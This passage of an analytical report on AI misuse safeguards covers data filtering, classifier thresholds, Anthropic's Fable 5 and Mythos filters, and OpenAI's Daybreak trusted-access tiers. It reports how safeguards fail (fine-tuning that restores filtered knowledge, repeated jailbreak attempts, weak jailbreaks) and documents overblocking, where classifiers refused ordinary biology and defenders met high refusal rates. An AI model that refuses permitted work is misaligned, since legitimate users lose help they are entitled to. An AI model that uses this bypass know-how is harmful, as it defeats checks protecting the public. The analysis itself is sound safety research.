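The experiments also confirmed that filtering fails when a user supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking fixed this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who could both fine-tune the model and supply documents. This matters less if anyone can find the passage with a search engine, because the model then adds less, although it may still help a novice understand and apply the information.

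The same weakness could be useful to a developer that keeps its model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could train one filtered model for everybody and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. A trusted vaccine researcher would then get the information that filtering had removed.

#### More precise filters, and stronger ones

Removing whole documents discards much harmless text, because risky passages are often in otherwise ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to test for dangerous abilities.

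The largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed instead, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens also did less damage to the model's ability in biology than removing documents. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models, though the models tested were far smaller than current ones.

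Rathi and Radford also tested the worry that a model must know about a danger to refuse to help with it. Earlier studies of offensive language had found that filtering could make models harder to train to respond safely. But Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. O'Brien and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact, so removing documents can keep a model from learning the facts much more easily than it can prevent the tendency.

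*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested whether developers could strengthen data filtering by also suppressing what a model learns. While training a model on filtered text, the researchers paused every 50 steps to train it to be worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to train each model on before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering and suppression. A standard method for removing knowledge after pre-training raised the figure only to 0.15 million. Suppression changed general performance little, and its advantage grew with model size.

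Although it represents twenty times the effort, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pre-training data and far less than the 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and a model may learn their vocabulary and style well before it can answer hard medical questions. Developers should be cautious about quoting either figure as the effort needed to undo a safeguard.

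Tests of data filtering also need an unfiltered model for comparison, which isn't always available. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) discusses Evo 2, a biological model whose developers left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Other researchers found that fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities, but without an unfiltered version, nobody can tell how much of the missing ability they recovered.

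Another objection to filtering is that users can't see it. When a model refuses a request, users learn that a rule exists and can complain about it, but a gap in the model's knowledge looks like ordinary ignorance. *Position* warns that a censor could use keyword filters to remove particular historical events, and could influence other developers' models by altering the public data used to train them. This is more an argument for disclosing what is filtered than for leaving dangerous biology unfiltered. Disclosure was poor in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

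### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. According to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. It said it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

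Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, internal version without the cuts | 90.5% |

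The cuts met Moonshot's own aim. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have outscored its open-weight rival on this test, but the released model came in slightly behind. The share of tasks the model failed also doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. However, the version without the cuts had gained 57 points over K3, and the cuts removed fewer than 10 of them, so the released K3.1 Pro is still a far better tool for an attacker than K3.

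One reason is probably that the cuts took effect only after K3 had been trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training. Leaving material out of that later training can't remove what K3 had already learned, so it is a weaker intervention than filtering the training data from the start, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

Filtering may also be poorly suited to hacking in general. Exploiting a flaw requires detailed knowledge of how software works and persistence through trial and error, and a good programming model learns both from ordinary code. Moonshot deliberately kept that training. The Decoder suggested that K3 had been weak at hacking because it had learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's Claude, whose safeguards block advanced offensive requests. US officials have accused Moonshot of copying Claude in this way. If that explanation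 is right, K3 had already seen little hacking material, and its successor's jump to 81% shows how far general training can make up for that.

The effect on legitimate users is harder to judge. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so the cuts did not ruin it as a programming tool. We would need the coding score of the version without the cuts to know how much they reduced its coding ability. Security testers do lose some capability, because the 9.5-point reduction affects companies testing their own systems as well as intruders.

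In December 2026, AISI tested the released Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated corporate networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced in June and kept under restricted access. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the figures for one small network, on which Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and the networks had no human defenders. Neither model completed the hardest network. Still, each successful attack by Kimi cost only about $42.

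Kimi did not refuse any of the tasks, and the testers did not have to jailbreak or modify it. TechInformed had reported a similar result from a British and American government evaluation of K3, whose safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. How long refusal training survives tampering therefore hardly matters to an attacker with either model. The data cuts were the only safeguard that made a measurable difference, and they left K3.1 Pro roughly level with a model that Anthropic restricts to approved organisations.

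## Classifiers around the model and where to set the threshold

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can check every request before the model answers it and every answer before the user reads it, which is impossible with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. No staff could read that much text, so developers use classifiers, which score each request or answer for how likely it is to break the rules. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system blocks the request or sends it elsewhere. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also more legitimate users, so the developer has to decide how many legitimate users it is willing to block to stop one more attacker.

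### From written rules to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method on which Anthropic still models its filters. The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The researchers call the allowed list essential for limiting wrongful refusals, because it teaches the classifier where a forbidden subject ends.

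The next step is to produce training examples for the classifier in bulk. A language model with no safety training writes requests that cover both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. To vary these examples, the researchers translate them, paraphrase them and combine them with known jailbreaks. They also add a large pool of ordinary harmless text. When the policy changes, they can edit the constitution and generate a new training set from it.

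They then train two classifiers. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer while the main model is still writing it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimises the sum of two kinds of error:

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over all tokens of (error in predicting whether the whole answer is harmful)

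The second term penalises the classifier at every token, so it learns to recognise early where an answer is heading. The first term, weighted by λ, helps it keep its general language ability. As training goes on, the researchers gradually replace the score at each token with the highest score so far. This matches live use, where a single score above the threshold irreversibly ends the answer.

### What early versions cost

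Anthropic tuned its first prototype classifier for robustness, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An estimated 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

For a later version, the researchers expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. This version covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a test set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Computing costs rose by 23.7%, and refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. When the researchers applied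 the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. How often ordinary users are wrongly blocked evidently depends on how much the rules cover as well as on how good the classifier is.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found weaknesses in scoring requests and answers separately, so they built a classifier that reads each answer together with its request. It was more robust but used 50% more compute. To reduce this, they first screened traffic with a linear probe, which needs much less compute because it only takes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations, numbers the model already produces as it writes. During a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the larger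 classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because the probe only escalates traffic and never blocks anything by itself.

| System | Computing cost, compared with the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of separate classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
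| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, the final system refused 0.05% and the older pair 0.073%, a much smaller improvement than the more than sevenfold one suggested by comparing the final rate with the 0.38% from 2025. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The clearest gain is in compute, which fell about fortyfold from the single classifier. The robustness figure is promising but rests on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

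OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage checks whether a conversation concerns a high-harm topic such as biology, while Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Let C_block be the cost of blocking a legitimate request and C_miss the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Answering is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The system should therefore block when

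p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_block ÷ (C_block + C_miss)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrongful block, the system should block any request whose probability of being harmful is above a threshold of 1 in 1,000. That includes a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless, because its 0.2% chance of being harmful is above the threshold. The threshold can still be right even though nearly all blocked users will be correct that their request was innocent.

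A classifier's score is rarely a true probability. Harmful examples are much more common in its training data than in live traffic, so a score of 0.5 may correspond to a very small real chance of harm. Developers therefore set thresholds by counting errors on test data. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the false-positive rate to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Any such limit implies a ratio between C_miss and C_block.

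### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a model receives one million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the developer is choosing between two settings of the same classifier.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 99% | 95% |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 2% | 0.3% |
| Harmful requests caught | 99 | 95 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | about 20,000 | about 3,000 |
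| Harmful share of everything blocked | 0.5% | 3.1% |

Setting A catches four more harmful requests than setting B and blocks about 17,000 more legitimate ones, or about 4,250 for each extra catch. Setting B is therefore better only if a miss does less harm than about 4,250 wrongful blocks. The threshold rule gives the same answer. About 4 in 17,000 of the requests that A blocks and B allows are harmful, so blocking them is justified only when C_miss is more than about 4,250 times C_block.

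If each wrongful block wastes ten minutes of a user's time, 4,250 of them waste about 700 hours. Website vandalism probably does less damage than that and a weapon far more, so the same developer can reasonably choose B for one subject and A for another.

The result also depends on how many requests are harmful, which developers don't know. If only 10 of the million requests were harmful, A would catch 0.4 more of them on average for the same 17,000 wrongful blocks, and the break-even point would rise to 42,500. A developer that overestimates how many harmful requests it receives will set its filter too strictly, even if it has measured the classifier's accuracy perfectly.

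Catch rates per request can also mislead, because attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who made 14 attempts would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. At 1%, they would need 69 attempts. But one answer is rarely enough to build a weapon, so Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which would unlock nearly every step. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that Fable's protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades", useful for slowing attackers down but unlikely to stop those with time and resources.

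### Fallbacks

A developer can send flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flagged a request at launch, for example, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic argued in its launch post that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

In the threshold rule, falling back to a weaker model lowers C_block. Suppose the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much to a legitimate user as the stronger model's. A wrongful block then does only a fifth as much harm as a refusal, and in the worked example setting A becomes the better choice once a miss does more harm than about 850 refusals, instead of 4,250. A developer with a good fallback should therefore block more requests than one without, which means its users are interrupted more often but less severely.

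The weaker model may also help an attacker, so a fallback prevents only the difference between the two models. If C_fallback is the harm the weaker model would do by answering a harmful request, the rule becomes

p > C_block ÷ (C_block + C_miss − C_fallback)

When the weaker model is nearly as dangerous as the stronger one, C_fallback approaches C_miss and the threshold approaches 1, so switching models rarely makes sense. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the September 2026 successor, the classifiers fired consistently across the company's tests of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them. An attacker using Fable 5.1 can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 would give, but Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift beyond that model.

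A fallback also helps some legitimate users less than others. Someone asking about a blood test may not notice the switch, but a drug designer who chose Fable for abilities that Opus lacks loses most of the benefit. C_block averages over both users, so it understates the drug designer's loss.

Telling users about a fallback can also lead to more false positives. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards on requests related to developing frontier language models, but Anthropic made them visible after complaints. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The argument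 for secrecy is plausible, but users can't report a wrongful block they don't know about, so the low false-positive rate of a hidden safeguard is hard for anyone outside the company to check.

### Safety margins

Anthropic creates a safety margin by setting the threshold below the line in its policy. In its post on Fable 5's return to service, Anthropic says it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

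Setting the threshold well below the policy line leaves a margin that helps catch harmful requests that look milder than they are. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because the classifier will still catch a harmful request if a jailbreak lowers its score only a little. A weak jailbreak may then unlock only requests in the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic classed the Amazon finding that led to the June export controls as a weak jailbreak of this kind.

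A wide margin blocks harmless requests near the line, which almost entirely burdens people whose legitimate work lies there, such as the defenders whose tasks Anthropic classes as low-risk dual use. It also leads to more alarming headlines, because any trick that gets a harmless answer out of the blocked band counts as a bypass. Outsiders then need some way to tell whether a bypass produced content the policy prohibits or only harmless content blocked by the margin.

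### Fable 5's biology filter

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it set an exceptionally wide margin by blocking nearly all of biology and most of chemistry. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic no longer trusted such a narrow filter because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and because the new model was better at real scientific tasks. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift.

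During launch week, an outside tester, seconds0, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The filter blocked 43 of them (36%), including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The results show that the filter was responding to the subject and could barely distinguish safe from dangerous biology. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that it treated school biology more harshly than virology, and exam questions are unlike most real requests.

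Anthropic's own early figure, that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, sounded much milder. One practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK took this to mean "a roughly 5% false-positive rate", but the figure covers every fallback, including correct ones, as The Hacker News (2026) points out. The practitioner also said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards far more often in testing. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, which averages over all users, most of whom may never ask about biology or hacking. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and the filter interrupted every one, the overall share of sessions with a fallback could still be below 5%.

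Users complained loudly about the overblocking. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it became a running joke, with one observer writing that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. An automatic fallback to Opus probably did little harm to users with school-level questions, since Opus could answer them just as well. The interrupted sessions were more serious, as was the loss to researchers who needed Fable's additional ability.

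On August 7, Anthropic announced an updated classifier. Over several weeks, it had revised the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give clinicians more help.

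Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and requests in these fields now go to the newer Opus 5. Fable 5 therefore remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic illustrates how hard it is to separate beneficial from harmful work with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks work on toxins also blocks this kind of research, but allowing such work may help a poisoner. Anthropic intends to serve these researchers through verified access, because better wording in the constitution can't resolve such cases.

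Anthropic defends the broad launch on the grounds that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. The dates support this, since the rewrite came 59 days after launch and people in other fields had about 40 days' use of Fable 5 in the meantime, even with the June suspension. A biologist sent to Opus was also no worse off than before the launch. The defence is weaker as a reason for leaving the filter broad. Once the model is out and most customers are satisfied, the remaining problems affect only a minority, and the developer has less commercial pressure to fix them than it would have had to finish a delayed product.

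### Cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

The cybersecurity filter became stricter in June, after the Amazon report, and looser in September with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session than the previous ones on Fable 5.

Elsewhere on the same page, Anthropic describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't quite the same as 60% fewer interventions, because interventions include correct blocks. Some of the reduction also came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code but may not develop exploits for them, so some requests that the old filter correctly blocked under the old policy are now allowed. Allowing them reduces interventions without making the classifier more accurate. If the comparison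 is with the stricter filter in force since June, part of the improvement also only reverses that month's increase.

Precision also improved somewhat. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions from older models and used another model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5 or the smaller Sonnet 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable at hacking. Because Sonnet 5's filter was lighter, it also missed some of the prohibited searches for flaws in compiled programs.

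Requests for penetration testing, exploit development and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November model keeps strong safeguards in both cybersecurity and biology. Organisations whose work these safeguards hinder can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser restrictions, through Anthropic's recently expanded verification programmes.

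### Which error rates remain unpublished

The announcements of these changes give percentage reductions but not the original rates. If the launch filter blocked every elementary biology question, an 85% cut would still leave about one in seven blocked, but if it blocked one in five, only 3% would still be blocked. Anthropic hasn't said what share of legitimate biology or security requests Fable blocked before or after either update. It also described the 85% figure differently in August, when it referred to biology-related fallbacks in general, than in September, when it referred to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

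The system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused none of a set of harmless but sensitive requests through the API, and 0.34% of them on Claude.ai. Anthropic ran those tests without the additional production safeguards, so they measure only the model's own tendency to refuse. Readers may mistake these figures for the missing number, which is how often the safeguards reroute harmless requests, such as a biologist's, to Opus.

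False negatives are harder to measure because a classifier doesn't flag the harmful requests it misses. Anthropic publishes results on its own test sets, and Fable 5.1's filters reached the top score on a collection of harmful cyber requests, but a score on known examples doesn't show how many unfamiliar ones the filters would miss. Anthropic says only that it verified the August biology filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

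Some details should stay secret, since exact thresholds could help attackers search for gaps. Overall error rates for broad groups of users would reveal much less, and they would show whether the August update improved Anthropic's classifier or only loosened its threshold. In the worked example, moving from setting A to setting B cuts wrongful blocks by 85%, the same percentage as Anthropic's reduction in biology fallbacks, but lets four more harmful requests through. A better classifier could make the same cut without missing any more. Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but an outsider would need the miss rates from before and after the update to check.

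## Giving verified users more access

When a defender and an attacker send the same request, the developer can still check who holds the account, what work they do, and whose systems they have permission to access. Trusted access programmes loosen restrictions for people who pass these checks.

The check has to be fairly good to be worth having. Suppose 100,000 people ask for help developing an exploit, and 1,000 of them, or 1 in 100, are attackers. The developer's check approves 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the attackers, which leaves 89,100 honest users and 50 attackers, or about 1 attacker in 1,800 approved users. With the earlier threshold of 1 in 1,000, the developer should refuse strangers and help approved users. But if a weaker check approved 20% of the attackers, about 1 in 450 approved users would be an attacker, and the developer should refuse everybody.

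Even the better check turns away 9,900 honest people, and it is too weak for some kinds of requests. If missing an attacker were a million times as bad as wrongly blocking an honest user, 1 attacker in 1,800 would still be far too many, so a developer has reason to deny some kinds of help even to verified users.

### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI has published its procedure in some detail. OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak, and its help page for applicants and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for companies, together cover seven steps:

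1. Identity check. Individuals prove who they are online. Companies go through a "Know Your Business" check, which runs through an outside firm, Persona.
2. Proof of affiliation. A company describes its security work and gets approval for particular staff and projects. The individual route doesn't list an employer among its requirements.
3. Approved use. Users agree to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers.
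4. Account security. Individuals need a physical security key, a small device without which nobody can use the programme from their account. Companies using GPT-6 Cyber, the most capable model in the programme, must by default also register the internet addresses they connect from.
5. Looser filters. Approval alone changes nothing. An administrator has to turn on the new settings for the approved staff or project.
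6. Monitoring. OpenAI continues to watch for misuse, and some requests still fail.
7. Withdrawal. Users can lose access, for instance if they didn't add a security key by October 1, 2026.

The third step is the hardest to verify. A company like Persona can check a passport or a business registration, but whether a user has permission to attack a particular server depends on a contract that OpenAI may never see. OpenAI relies partly on signed promises, known as legal attestations. In May it acknowledged that wider access would need more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

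### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched the programme as a pilot in February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and set aside $10 million in credits for defenders. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and a few organisations got more permissive models by invitation. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* notes that this version could analyse compiled software for flaws without the source code, which Anthropic still blocks on Fable.

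In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access and compared answers at neighbouring levels. One comparison used a request to write a demonstration exploit for a publicly known flaw, and the other used a request to try that exploit on a live server.

| Level | Write the demonstration exploit | Try it on a live server |
|---|---|---|
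| GPT-5.5, default | Blocks the request, or offers detection tools and repair advice instead | No example given |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Writes the exploit and documents it | Declines, and offers to check which of the user's own systems are exposed |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No example given | Prepares the attack and breaks into a test service to confirm that it works |

The default answer is close to a safe completion. It helps the user find out whether they are vulnerable but gives them nothing to attack with. With trusted access, the user gets a working exploit but has to run it themselves. At the highest level, the model does nearly all the work, which Linder and colleagues would score as the largest contribution to an attack.

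OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. The three levels therefore differed mostly in what users were allowed to do. OpenAI recommended the middle level for most defenders. At that level, safeguards still blocked users from stealing login details, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

#### Why looser filters weren't enough

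Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across leading models. OpenAI reorganised the programme that month into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work on general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red, for exploit development and simulated attacks using specialised ones. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of how often each model completes advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits or getting past a login:

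| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on the requests tested, because it removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but left the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. A developer that wants to help verified users with such requests has to train a separate model, or at least train one model to behave differently for different users. The test provides little evidence about the ordinary defensive tasks that Blue is for, such as reviewing code and analysing malware.

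The 95% figure also shows how completely approving a user can replace judging the request. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asks for a tool to bypass a computer's protection for saved browser data. The request mentions no client, permission or defensive purpose, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to it. A request like this might well fail the stricter policies in Linder and colleagues' framework, but Daybreak Red has to rely on vetting the account instead.

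#### The programme in November 2026

| Level | Who can get it | What it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | General-purpose models with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol, but not on newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newer models as well, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |

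These decisions matter more for GPT-6 Cyber because it is more skilled than the general-purpose model as well as more permissive, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber was only more permissive. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber outperforms the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. At launch, only a small group of Red customers could use the model.

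### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers one underlying model in two configurations, Fable for the general public and Mythos for approved organisations. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Mythos 5 drops Fable's restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity. The arrangement grew out of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 to "only a handful of organizations" (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it judged Fable 5's new safeguards good enough for a public release.

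Because Fable and Mythos share a model, approved users lose nothing in other subjects when they switch to the permissive version. But only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities, so someone who fully jailbroke Fable would have roughly what an approved organisation has. Jailbreaking OpenAI's public models can't release whatever GPT-6 Cyber learned from its specialised training, because the public models don't contain it.

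Organisations can get access to Mythos in several ways. Anthropic picks the companies and open-source projects that take part in Project Glasswing, and it also decides which other security teams to admit when they apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's published results for Glasswing count vulnerabilities, so it is hard to judge from them how widely the company has shared access. According to Shao, Google's similar Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without its cybersecurity guardrails.

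Anthropic's route for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program, is at a much earlier stage. It would serve the professional researchers whose requests Fable's filter still sends to Opus. In an announcement about its support for scientists, Anthropic says it is working with the US government on a programme that will let life sciences professionals use Mythos-class models for research and development. The company had enrolled the first participants and expected to increase access soon, but it didn't say how many there were, what the admission criteria were, or whether officials would help decide on individual applicants.

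A developer needs much less proof when little is at stake. In the same announcement, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. The head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit institute could qualify by filling in a form, and could then add the other researchers in the lab. This process is probably enough to prevent abuse of a discount, but if it were used for access to restricted virology, one verified person could vouch for a whole group whose members Anthropic had never checked.

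### Proposals for other kinds of tiers

#### Credentials for particular subjects

A user approved for Daybreak Red gets a more permissive model across much of cybersecurity. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes tying credentials to particular kinds of knowledge instead. The developer would define risk categories, such as advanced virology, and a classifier would assign each answer to a category. The system would release the answer only to users with the matching credential. Everyday answers would need no credential, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

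Wybitul suggests starting with a single restricted level for advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. To reach it, users would need an email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. If the classifier labelled an answer restricted with high confidence, the system would refuse and show the user which credential to get. In borderline cases it would continue the answer but keep a record for review. Finer categories would be more selective than a general upgrade to a permissive model, because a virologist could get restricted virology answers without getting help with exploits.

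The paper's second proposal is to build the classifier into the model. A separate filter is often smaller than the model it checks, so it may be unable to interpret answers that the model can. Wybitul would use gradient routing, a training method that controls which parts of a model learn from which texts. When the model trained on virology texts, only a small "expert module" would learn from them. The model would also learn to open a gate to the module whenever a task required that knowledge, and opening the gate would trigger the credential check.

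The module could work only if the restricted knowledge stayed inside it. Much of virology overlaps with ordinary biology, so if the rest of the model learned enough from biology textbooks, it could answer restricted questions without the module. The developer would also have to choose the categories before the main training, when it may not yet know which subjects will turn out to be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a filtered model with a separate database for trusted users, which avoids the second problem because the developer can change a database at any time.

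Either version could also block a lot of ordinary learning. In the paper's main example, a user asks which features of viruses human antibodies recognise. The question triggers the virology gate, and the system withholds the answer because the user has no credential. Any biology student might ask the same question. Unless the categories are very precise, the scheme bans whole topics for everyone except people at recognised institutions.

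#### Three tiers of AI system

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes sorting whole AI systems into tiers and letting public bodies oversee who may use each tier. Tier 1, "AI for Learning", would be open to anyone, including anonymous users, and its models could be downloadable. Tier 2, "AI for Exploration", would serve researchers and developers, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with the system's capability. Tier 3 would contain the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use them, and only for approved purposes, and nobody could download them freely.

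Each system gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Its tier is the highest of the four:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A tutoring model of modest ability would score 1 on every criterion and stay in Tier 1. If its developer let it act on outside systems for long periods without supervision, its autonomy score would push it towards Tier 3 even though its knowledge had not changed, and declaring a harmless purpose could not lower the tier.

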